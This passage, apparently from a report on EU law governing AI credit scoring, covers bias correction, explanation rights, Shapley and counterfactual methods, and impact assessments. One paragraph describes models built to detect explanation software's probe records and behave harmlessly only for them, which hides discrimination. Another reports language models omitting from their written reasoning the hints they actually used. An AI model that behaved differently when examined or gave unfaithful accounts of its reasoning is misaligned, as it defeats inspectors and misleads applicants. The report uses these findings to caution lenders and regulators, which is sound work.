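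The Court has been more lenient about outreach. A bank that advertises in a mostly Roma district, or helps people there document their income, runs much less legal risk than one that changes its cut-offs. But outreach won't help if the people who respond still score too low to get credit.

Weerts and colleagues mainly argue that lawyers classify too many corrections as positive action because they assume that the uncorrected model is neutral. If distorted payment records give majority applicants an unfair advantage, a provider that removes the distortion is avoiding discrimination, not favouring anyone. Likewise, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights did not regard the adjustment in the Breeze case as preferential treatment.

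Whether correcting a score counts as preventing discrimination depends on why the groups differ. If a 10-point gap in recorded defaults comes from the way staff granted payment holidays, correcting it prevents discrimination. But the gap may reflect lower wages and insecure jobs. Offsetting it is then closer to positive action, and the lender has a better case for leaving it alone. Weerts and colleagues concede that nobody can tell the two causes apart using the data set alone. The lender needs other evidence, such as a review of how branches handled requests for payment holidays.

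Lenders have good reason not to aim for equal approval rates across groups by default. Chhun and colleagues conclude that neither French nor EU law appears to require them in finance. They read *Test-Achats* as limiting what insurers may put into a pricing model, so average premiums for men and women may still differ. A lender that forces approval rates to match does more than the law seems to require and risks a claim from the applicants who lose out.

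### What "correction" covers in Article 4a

The wording of Article 4a of the EU AI Act supports using sensitive data to change a model as well as to test it. The article covers bias "detection and correction" and requires deleting the data once the bias "has been corrected", which presupposes that someone has worked to correct it. Recital 9 of the Digital Omnibus on AI describes both detection and correction as a substantial public interest, the phrase the GDPR uses for one of its exceptions.

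For a provider, reweighting is the method that paragraph 1 most clearly covers. Van Bekkum reads the permission in the old Article 10(5) as covering bias in the data sets, which is what reweighting corrects. A constraint on training is also a correction in the ordinary sense, but it is less certain that paragraph 1 covers it if the bias comes from the algorithm's design.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* infers from the deletion rule that developers can use sensitive data only during training, and points out that this is a problem for continually retrained models. A scoring company that refits its model every year would have to collect ethnicity data again each time. If it refitted the model without that data, the bias could return.

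Separate cut-offs are hard to reconcile with Article 4a, even leaving equality law aside. The bank would have to keep asking every new applicant for their origin indefinitely, so it would never reach the point where it had to delete the data.

A bank that buys its credit score from a scoring company can't pass individual survey answers to that company, which alone controls the training. On its own, the bank can do little more than change decisions at the cut-off, which is the correction most likely to be unlawful. It should probably demand a corrected version from the company and secure the right to do so in its contract.

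The exemption for older models might also lead a lender to leave a known bias in a credit score, because correcting it could count as a significant change of design and end the exemption.

### The price in accuracy and profit

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tests three kinds of correction on 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe, with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. It measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

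| Model | AUC | Disadvantaged subgroup's approval rate relative to the others' |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| After reweighting | 0.011 lower than before | 0.85 |
| After adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The logistic regression contained no sensitive attributes, yet it approved the subgroup only two-thirds as often as other applicants. Even among people who would repay, it approved the subgroup 16.5 percentage points less often, so risk does not fully explain the difference. The neural network was more accurate but less equal. Reweighting raised the ratio of approval rates to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 1.1 points, so the model misranked about one more in every 90 pairs of a repaying and a defaulting applicant. The neural network with adversarial debiasing was more accurate and more equal than the logistic regression. A lender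 that replaced a simple score with a corrected neural network could therefore improve on both measures, but its model would be opaque.

It is much less clear who the disadvantaged people were. In the abstract, Alcarva calls them a "marginalized ethno-socioeconomic subgroup" but does not explain how the study assigned people to it. If it used addresses or incomes, part of the gap reflects poverty, and the results might differ for ethnic origin alone. One lender's figures also can't establish how much other lenders would lose by correcting their scores. The study probably can't show how well a corrected model would judge refused applicants either, because nobody observes whether they would have repaid.

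Both lending studies found that leaving out the characteristic does not make a score fair, but their results for complex models differ. Machine-learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical methods under all three regimes in Kelley and Ovchinnikov's simulations, but more in Alcarva's data. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) reports Bono and colleagues' finding that gaps between groups need not come from a model's complexity and may reflect the structure of the credit data. This may explain why the two studies differ. A lender therefore can't tell from the type of model whether it needs correcting.

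AUC is also a poor guide to profit, because it counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. If a default costs the bank €3,000 and a repaid loan earns it €300, one bad approval cancels the income from ten good ones. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* summarises a 2022 study of credit scoring that judged corrections by profit. That study favoured comparing error rates between groups, since wrong approvals and wrong refusals have different costs, and treated the choice of correction as a business decision within the limits regulators accept. Chhun and colleagues describe researchers as divided over whether fairness must reduce accuracy. Where groups default at different rates, some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, but better data on a neglected group can improve both fairness and accuracy.

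### Choosing a correction and recording it

Chhun and colleagues suggest comparing the gap in the model's predictions with the gap in actual outcomes. Suppose 20% of B borrowers and 10% of A borrowers default, but the model predicts 24% and 10%. The model has widened the gap from 10 points to 14, and the provider should look first at how it was trained. If the model predicts 20% and 10%, it only reproduces the actual gap, and the provider should look at the data. The comparison assumes that the recorded outcomes are sound, so the provider has to check those first.

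It makes sense to start with corrections that apply the same rule to every applicant, first repairing the recorded outcomes, then removing inputs that add little, and only then reweighting or constraining. For each version, the provider should record approval rates, errors and expected losses for every group it can measure. Chhun and colleagues warn that a strong correction for gender can worsen the results by age. They also recommend training critical models several times with different random starting points, because the measured bias varies between runs. If the ratio between approval rates rises from 0.80 to 0.84 after a correction but varies by 0.05 between identical runs, the provider hasn't shown an improvement.

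The record should also contain the evidence about the cause, the legal reason for the chosen step, the name of the person who accepted the remaining gap, and the date staff deleted the sensitive data. Chhun and colleagues suggest that the board approve a written fairness policy rather than leave these choices to data scientists alone.

A record of the alternatives a lender tested can hurt the lender as well as protect it. If the record shows that reweighting would have raised the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 for a trivial loss of accuracy, and the lender kept the old model, it will struggle to prove that the old model was necessary. A lender that never looked for alternatives must still justify the difference, and it would have nothing to show the court.

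## Explaining a credit refusal by an opaque model

A rejected applicant usually gets a short message but never sees the lender's file of tests and corrections, and has to find out which law lets them ask for more information. In the running example, the scoring company sells the bank a score produced by several hundred decision trees, and the bank has just turned someone down.

### Who owes what to whom

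The scoring company has to tell the bank how to read the score. Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, its performance for particular groups where appropriate, and any technical features that help to explain an output. Without these instructions, a bank that receives a score of 45 can't tell whether it means a 9% or a 19% risk of default, or whether anyone tested the score on people under 25.

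Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people who work with the score can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. They should also remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Article 26 requires the bank to assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The arrangement at De Volksbank would fit poorly with these requirements, because a loan officer who isn't told why the light is red has little basis for overruling it.

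Neither article gives the applicant anything to ask for. Three other provisions do:

- Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect the person significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved".
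- Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever an assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing, even if a loan officer has the last word. The consumer can ask the lender for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their own view, and a review of the decision.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
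| Instructions for reading the score (AI Act, Article 13) | Scoring company | Bank | 2 December 2027 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Scoring company | Bank, which must then supply trained staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | Deployer, normally the bank | Applicant | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Information about the logic (GDPR, Article 15) | Whoever takes the automated decision | Applicant | Already applies |
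| Human intervention (Consumer Credit Directive) | Bank | Applicant for a consumer loan | 20 November 2026, where national law has caught up |

The right to human intervention does little for an applicant if the reviewer only looks at the same score again, because nobody at the bank can tell how the model produced it. But the reviewer can set the score aside and compare the applicant's income with their expenses, which the directive requires the lender to assess anyway.

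### Whether applicants can use Article 86 yet

*Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on the Austrian social ministry's website, predates the Digital Omnibus on AI. It states that most of the AI Act's remaining provisions were expected to apply from 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus changed this. The European Parliament and Council then postponed the high-risk rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III but left Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, unchanged.

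But the right covers only decisions based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk is in the postponed Section 1. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the classification rules start to apply to Annex III systems in December 2027. Until then, a bank can argue that no credit score is legally high-risk.

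An applicant could reasonably reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that the legislators' reasons for the delay don't apply to explanations, because they were waiting for technical standards and national authorities, and a bank needs neither to explain a refusal. But Article 111(2) makes this argument hard to win. Its exemption for existing systems whose design has not changed significantly covers "this Regulation", and therefore Article 86. In a recital, the legislators asked for early application of Article 4a so that providers could prepare for their duties, but they wrote nothing similar about explanations. An applicant today should therefore not count on Article 86, and one whose bank keeps an old scoring system may not be able to use the article in 2028 either.

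Even for new systems, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In lending, it will probably matter mainly for mortgages where a loan officer really makes the decision, since the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover mortgages and Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover decisions made by a person. Article 86 also applies only if the scoring system counts as an AI system. *AI systems and a risk of discrimination in creditworthiness assessments* (Kalus, 2025) discusses whether the systems of traditional credit agencies meet that condition. The GDPR has no such condition and covers the processing of personal data by a logistic regression as well as by a neural network.

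Another gap may arise if the deployer is the credit agency rather than the lender, as in the example in the Commission's draft guidelines. The applicant would then have a right against the agency, which could argue that it made no decision. The Court of Justice (CJEU) has already addressed that argument under the GDPR.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how likely people are to pay. A woman identified as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal which elements it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.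 The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 GDPR, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 requires a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

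The judges were also worried that applicants could be left without an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no information about the logic involved, and the bank would owe it but generally couldn't provide it, because SCHUFA had not shared it.

Article 22 is also a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't object. A company that produces such scores needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It would struggle to rely on any of them. The loan contract is with the bank, and consent from someone who needs a loan is doubtful. The Wiesbaden court also had serious doubts about the German law on scoring, which regulates the use of a score but not its creation. The case went back to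 that court to decide whether a German exemption applied, according to the law firm Michalsons.

The Court of Justice did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to cover the scoring company, and a bank has some control over how much it relies on one. The best evidence of reliance is how often staff depart from the score. The score effectively decides if loan officers approve 2 of every 100 applicants below the cut-off, but not if they approve 40 after reading the files. In the second case, the scoring company falls outside Article 22. A contract clause that "the bank takes the final decision" shouldn't change either result.

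### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her creditworthiness insufficient. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company challenged the order in court, relying on trade secrecy. It lost in October 2019, when a federal court held that it had told CK too little. The company had said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

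That judgment was final, but CK got no further explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already done enough. CK sued again. By then there were clear signs that the company's account was false, because the information it had sent her showed a very good credit standing.

The Viennese court appointed an expert to determine what information CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check the company's answer, the expert also wanted it to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and the six months after hers.

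In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU found a genuine right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The law firm CMS reads this as ending a long debate about whether the GDPR contained one. Even if its system is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not follow either.

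The Court suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. The person must also be able to understand which of their data the company used. The CJEU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which would require more, but the summary isn't binding.

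A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant sees. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that this blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

The words "actually applied" matter most when the model is opaque. The company had given CK an explanation, but it didn't match what had happened. Because the Court did not adopt the expert's list, an applicant who receives a plausible explanation usually can't check it. The authority can check it if it asks for the model and has staff who can test it.

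### What courts, regulators and firms have done since

In March 2025 the regional court in Bamberg ordered SCHUFA to pay a claimant €1,000 for unlawful automated scoring, but other German courts have dismissed similar claims, often because the claimant could not show that a lender had relied heavily on the score. Rejected applicants seldom know whether the lender did so, which makes it difficult for them to meet the *SCHUFA* test, even though it is meant to protect them.

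In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had used automated decisions to refuse credit cards to applicants despite their good credit standing. The company had not adequately answered customers who asked why they were refused. The fine is a useful precedent because the regulator did not have to prove that any refusal was wrong.

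In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score that people can recalculate themselves. It runs from 100 to 999 points and is based on twelve published criteria. SCHUFA had previously refused to name its inputs, citing trade secrecy, but it was able to publish them and stay in business. It is hard to say how strongly the judgments influenced this change, since SCHUFA had also faced years of public criticism.

The Commission's separate Digital Omnibus proposal on data law would loosen the rule somewhat by letting a firm rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. This would help banks that make decisions online in seconds, but would leave the right to an explanation in place.

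### How Shapley values divide up a score

Most lenders would explain an individual score from an opaque model by using a method that works from outside the model after it has produced the score. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain fairly among the players of a game. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP.

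Suppose that a higher score is better and the average applicant gets 50. If the model is given only this applicant's income, and the software fills in the other inputs with values from other applicants, the score is 60. With only the postcode, it is 40. With both, it is 45. How much of the 5-point shortfall is attributed to each input depends on which one is added first.

| Order | Income's contribution | Postcode's contribution |
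|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 45 − 60 = −15 |
| Postcode first | 45 − 40 = +5 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +7.5 | −12.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to −5, exactly the difference between this applicant's score and the average one. For a model with $n$ inputs, where $v(S)$ is the score when the model knows only the inputs in the set $S$, the contribution of input $i$ is

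$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all inputs. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so software uses shortcuts or evaluates only a sample of them.

The postcode's −12.5 is its share of a difference in score, calculated by a rule that many people find fair. It is easy to misread because it is an average of −10 and −15, and neither of those figures is the number of points the applicant would gain by moving.

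### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with this income you would have been approved". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this method in 2017 as a way to explain automated decisions under the GDPR without revealing the model's inner workings. Their proposal is close to what the CJEU suggested in CK's case.

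Under the small formula from the beginning, the applicant with five years in the job and one missed payment had a 17% estimated probability of default, and the bank refuses everyone above 10%. Without the missed payment the estimate falls to about 8%, so the first counterfactual is "you would have got the loan if you had paid on time". The second is that the applicant would have got it after eleven years in the job, when the estimate drops just below 10%. Neither helps the applicant much this year, although the first is a reason to check whether the missed payment is recorded correctly.

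With an opaque model there may be thousands of such statements, and the lender chooses which to send. Suppose the applicant with a score of 45 needed 50 for approval, and another €400 a month in income would have been enough. The bank can truthfully write that a higher income would have led to approval. Yet according to the Shapley values, this applicant's income raised the score and the postcode brought it below the cut-off. Both explanations can be correct, because the bank's statement describes a change that would have led to approval, while the Shapley values describe how each factor contributed to the actual score. The bank has an obvious reason to prefer the explanation that doesn't mention where people live.

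*Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* (2025) points out that with a black-box model even the lender may not know what drives the score, and that a lender who does know often has little incentive to tell applicants. That incentive is most likely to be missing when an input predicts well but is easy to manipulate. For example, if having a finance app on one's phone raises the score and having a dating app lowers it, applicants who learn this will install the first and delete the second. The concern is real, but it is also a reason to doubt the input, since an input such as a missed payment remains informative even after everyone knows that it counts.

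### Where these explanations fall short

Different explanation methods often give different reasons for the same decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024), Satyapriya Krishna, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 84% of whom had run into such disagreements in their daily work. They found that practitioners had no agreed way to settle these disagreements and often used whichever method they liked best. The reasons in a refusal letter may therefore depend on the bank's choice of explanation method as well as on its model.

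Even a single method needs a reference group. The explanation above started from the average applicant's 50 points and had to account for a shortfall of 5. If the bank starts from approved applicants, whose average might be 65, the shortfall is 20, and an input that looked helpful may now count against the person. Neither reference is wrong, but an applicant who doesn't know which one the bank used can't interpret the numbers.

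Correlated inputs cause more problems, and they matter most for discrimination. Suppose a model uses only income, and this applicant's income lowers the score from 50 to 40. People in the applicant's district earn less than average, so someone who knows only the postcode would predict a score of 44. One version of the Shapley method uses this correlation to fill in missing inputs. If income comes first, it contributes −10 and the postcode contributes nothing. If the postcode comes first, it contributes −6 and income contributes −4. The averages are −7 for income and −3 for the postcode, so the explanation attributes part of the lower score to an input the model never used.

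The other common version fills in missing inputs as if they were unrelated. It correctly gives the unused postcode a contribution of zero, but it scores many combinations of inputs that hardly ever occur, such as a very high income with years of benefit payments. It can also hide a proxy. If a model spreads the postcode's −12.5 points evenly over postcode, usual supermarket and commuting distance, each gets about −4, and a letter that lists only the largest contributions may omit all three.

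A dishonest lender can exploit those artificial combinations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real records but switched to a harmless rule when they detected the artificial records that explanation software creates. On a German credit data set, this hid a model's reliance on gender. The experiment shows that an inspector can't treat such software's output as proof of what a model does.

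Large language models add a newer problem because they can write their own explanations, which may be false. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old by now, and newer ones may have different rates. But a lender that sends applicants a language model's explanation of its own decision needs evidence that the explanation is true, because a plausible one is not enough after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

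Finally, an explanation of one refusal cannot show how a score affects a group. In the earlier example of the mostly Roma district, 40% of applicants there were refused under the score with postcodes, compared with about 19% elsewhere. Each of the 200 people refused could get an accurate letter about their own file, but none of them would learn either percentage from it. Some would see that their postcode had lowered their score, which may help in a later claim. If the model had instead learned a proxy from spending habits, the letters would mention only spending.

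Someone has to compare individual refusals to find a pattern. *European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) recommends that equality bodies use their complaint-handling and inquiry powers to detect discrimination by algorithms. A body that receives 50 similar letters from one district has a reason to ask for the refusal rates.

### Using only readable models

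Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on models that people can read from the start, rather than on explanations of black boxes. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace it. Otherwise the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the person affected can't tell when.

A readable model does not have to be as crude as the small formula. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

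$$z=f_1(\text{missed payments})+f_2(\text{years in job})+f_3(\text{income})$$

The curves can bend to fit the data, so the first missed payment might matter a lot and the fifth hardly at all. Anyone can see from a curve how many points an applicant loses for a given value, whatever the other inputs are. The order of the inputs also stops mattering, because income adds the same amount to $z$ wherever it comes. The bank can then send the applicant the calculation it actually used, in words and a few numbers.

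A lender that chooses a readable model may lose some accuracy, which is the usual objection to such models, but how much depends on the model. In Alcarva's data, the logistic regression misranked about one more in every 17 pairs of a repaying and a defaulting borrower than the neural network did, which is a lot of money for a large lender. But a plain regression is the weakest readable model. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets in table form, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on such data. Credit files are mostly tables, so a good additive model should recover much of the accuracy the regression loses, though only a test on the lender's own data can show how much.

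Complex models can also benefit people whom older scores exclude. *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Services* cites a study of the American online lender Upstart, which found that a traditional model would have rejected more than 30% of the borrowers with credit scores below 680 whom Upstart funded. Some of them might not get loans if opaque models were banned. But it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the additional data, which a readable model could also use. In the EU, the Consumer Credit Directive already excludes some of that data.

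Readability has limits. A model with 300 curves is readable only in theory. When income and postcode are closely related, the fitting procedure may divide the points between them almost arbitrarily, so even an exact account of the calculation can mislead readers about what matters. A readable score can also discriminate, but a postcode penalty appears as a line in a table, where the bank's lawyers and anyone else with access can see it.

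The AI Act does not require readable models, since "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 leaves the choice to the provider. For consumer loans, it seems better to start with a readable model and demand evidence for anything else. A bank that wants to use the model with several hundred trees should first show how many more defaults it prevents than the best additive model on the same applicants. If the difference is only a handful a year, the bank will find it hard to justify a score whose refusals it can only approximately explain.

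## Assessing the system before use and inspecting it afterwards

Once the high-risk duties apply, the scoring company in the running example must check its own model against the AI Act before selling it. The bank then assesses the harm the score could do and sends the results to its supervisor, who may or may not carry out an inspection.

### How a provider certifies its own system

In a conformity assessment, a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. For some products, EU law requires a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out such checks. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of credit-scoring systems follow a procedure called internal control, which involves no notified body. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only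 biometric ones may need one.

*Annex VI*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the procedure. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after launch match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking, and registers the system in an EU database.

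The scoring company might find that its file contains approval rates by sex and age but nothing on ethnic origin. Annex VI doesn't specify whether that is a failure, so the company has to decide whether it has examined its data well enough under Article 10. An honest provider could reasonably reach either conclusion, but the company loses sales if it decides that it hasn't.

Under the 2021 proposal, the conformity assessment for a bank that built its own credit score would have been part of the regular review in which supervisors examine the bank's risks and capital. The final Act dropped this, so a bank now certifies its own model, as the scoring company does. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can still require notified bodies to assess credit scoring systems by adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

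### The bank's assessment under Article 27

The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private firms that use high-risk AI are therefore exempt. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this scope as too limited and the procedural safeguards as minimal.

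The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out what the assessment must contain. The table gives answers the bank in the running example might write.

| Required content | A useful answer from the bank |
|---|---|
| The processes in which the bank will use the system | Online applications for personal loans; the score alone refuses anyone above a 10% risk of default |
| The period and frequency of use | Every application, about 10,000 a year, with a full review after two years |
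| The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, especially those with short credit histories and those living in the mostly Roma district; partners who depend on the loan |
| The specific risks of harm to them | A refusal rate in the district that is twice the rate elsewhere; refusals based on a payment wrongly recorded as missed |
| Human oversight | Two trained officers who may set the score aside, with a monthly count of how often they do |
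| Measures if the harm occurs | The gap at which a named manager suspends the score; a complaints procedure; a second look at past refusals |

A bank making little effort could fill in the same six rows with "lending", "continuous", "customers", "possible bias", "staff supervision" and "corrective action", because Article 27 sets no minimum level of detail. The bank must also take account of the information the scoring company supplies. If the company says little about how the score performs for particular groups, the fourth row will be weak however hard the bank tries.

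The bank must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment or one made by the provider. It must update the assessment when any of the six elements changes. The bank sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not have to publish them. Article 27 does not require it to consult anyone, although the preamble encourages consultation. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, asked for assessments to be meaningfully transparent in practice and to involve affected people throughout. It also wanted assessors to know something about fundamental rights.

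In the example in the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, the credit agency is the deployer and the bank is a "third party". On that reading, the agency would have to write the assessment and describe lending processes that it doesn't run.

### Cross-references to data protection assessments

Banks already write a similar document, the data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which automated credit decisions normally do. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" the data protection one where the two overlapped. The European Parliament and Council replaced that wording in July 2026, and a bank may now refer to the relevant sections of its data protection assessment or copy them into the fundamental rights assessment. The AI Office, the Commission department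 responsible for the Act, must include the same option in the questionnaire it is developing for deployers.

This saves work on the first three rows of the table, because a data protection assessment already describes what the bank does with applicants' data and whose data they are. It helps less with the fourth row, on harm. A bank might have excellent security, a short retention period and a valid legal basis for every item of data, and still refuse Roma applicants twice as often as others. If it fills in the fourth row by citing a chapter on data security, it follows the new wording but does little to assess the harm to applicants.

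Data protection assessments are supposed to cover other rights too, but those rights receive limited attention in practice, according to a method that Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, wrote for the Commission's research department. He argues in it that assessors who start from data protection use its categories to justify their final decision, which obscures their reasoning about other rights (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). His earlier, shorter paper, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), set out the legal obligations and the key elements of a model template.

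### Rating each right separately

Mantelero's method dates from May 2026 and is meant as advice for researchers applying for EU funding. The text includes a notice that it "does not constitute official EU guidance", and banks don't have to use it. It is still relevant here because its annex mentions credit scoring as a use that can affect consumer protection rights, and because Mantelero designed it to fit the duties in the AI Act.

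The assessor takes one right at a time and considers how likely harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to put right. The result for each right is one of four levels: low, medium, high or very high. There are no numerical scores, and the assessor does not average the levels across rights. An assessment of the score with the postcode deduction might look like this (the ratings are invented):

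| Right | Reasons | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Doubles refusals in the district; affects 500 applicants a year; most will never find out why | Very high |
| Data protection | Ordinary financial data, well secured | Low |
| Consumer protection | Some applicants turn to more expensive lenders | Medium |
| Effective remedy | Working complaints procedure with human review | Low |

If the bank converted these levels to numbers from 1 to 4 and averaged them, it would get 2, or "medium", and might go ahead. Good data security would then have offset discrimination, even though it doesn't help the people the bank refuses. If the bank keeps the ratings separate, it has to deal with the "very high" in the first row.

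The ratings still depend on the assessor's judgement. Another assessor might rate the same discrimination "high" because personal loans are small, and neither could prove the other wrong. Measured refusal rates would narrow the disagreement, but the bank has to obtain them first. Staff may also treat the table as a form to complete. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns that the temptation to reduce the assessment to a simple checklist is strong and inherently dangerous.

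### How firms assess high-risk systems now

The best evidence on current practice comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, an advisory body. Researchers carried out 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, ten with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and twelve with outside experts. The interviews covered systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits, but not credit scoring.

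None of the providers and deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. They knew more about discrimination than the people the agency had interviewed for a similar report in 2020, but their assessments were not necessarily better. They rarely mentioned other rights. No one working on education systems mentioned the right to education, and no one in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

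People working on the same system sometimes disagreed about whether it was high-risk. Many interviewees said they relied on human oversight to reduce risks. FRA doubts that this is enough, since the person checking may trust the system too much or share its biases. In its press release, FRA (2025) describes the effectiveness of firms' current measures as unproven.

The agency does not claim its sample is representative. The interviews also took place before the duties applied and before any official template existed, so firms had little to follow. But organisations that agree to discuss their high-risk systems with a human rights agency are probably more careful than average. Banks might do better because they have far more experience of testing models than schools or job agencies do, though the case study of De Volksbank gives little reason to expect this.

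### How the duties fit banking law

Banks already follow rules on models, data and internal control, and the AI Act lets them reuse much of what they do to comply. Under Article 17, a bank that follows the governance rules in financial services law meets most of the duty to have a quality management system. It must still set up a risk management system, monitor the AI system after launch and report serious incidents. It can keep the technical documentation and logs required by the Act with the records it keeps under banking law.

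In 2025 the European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for the EU's bank supervisors, compared the Act with existing law on banks and payment firms, concentrating on credit scoring. A summary by the law firm Linklaters, *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services*, reports that the authority described to the Commission how financial law already addresses key requirements of the Act. The authority found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Under its 2020 guidelines on granting loans, banks that use automated models should already be detecting and preventing bias in them.

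That saves a bank money on compliance, but the two sets of rules have different aims. Banking rules mainly protect the bank from losses. Suppose 95% of borrowers belong to a majority whose predicted and actual default rates are both 10%, and 5% belong to a minority whose predicted rate is 24% and actual rate is 20%. Across all borrowers, the model predicts a default rate of 10.7%, and the actual rate is 10.5%. A team checking the bank's solvency would be pleased with that result, even though the error falls entirely on the minority. The bank would lose a little business because of the error, but its capital would not be in danger.

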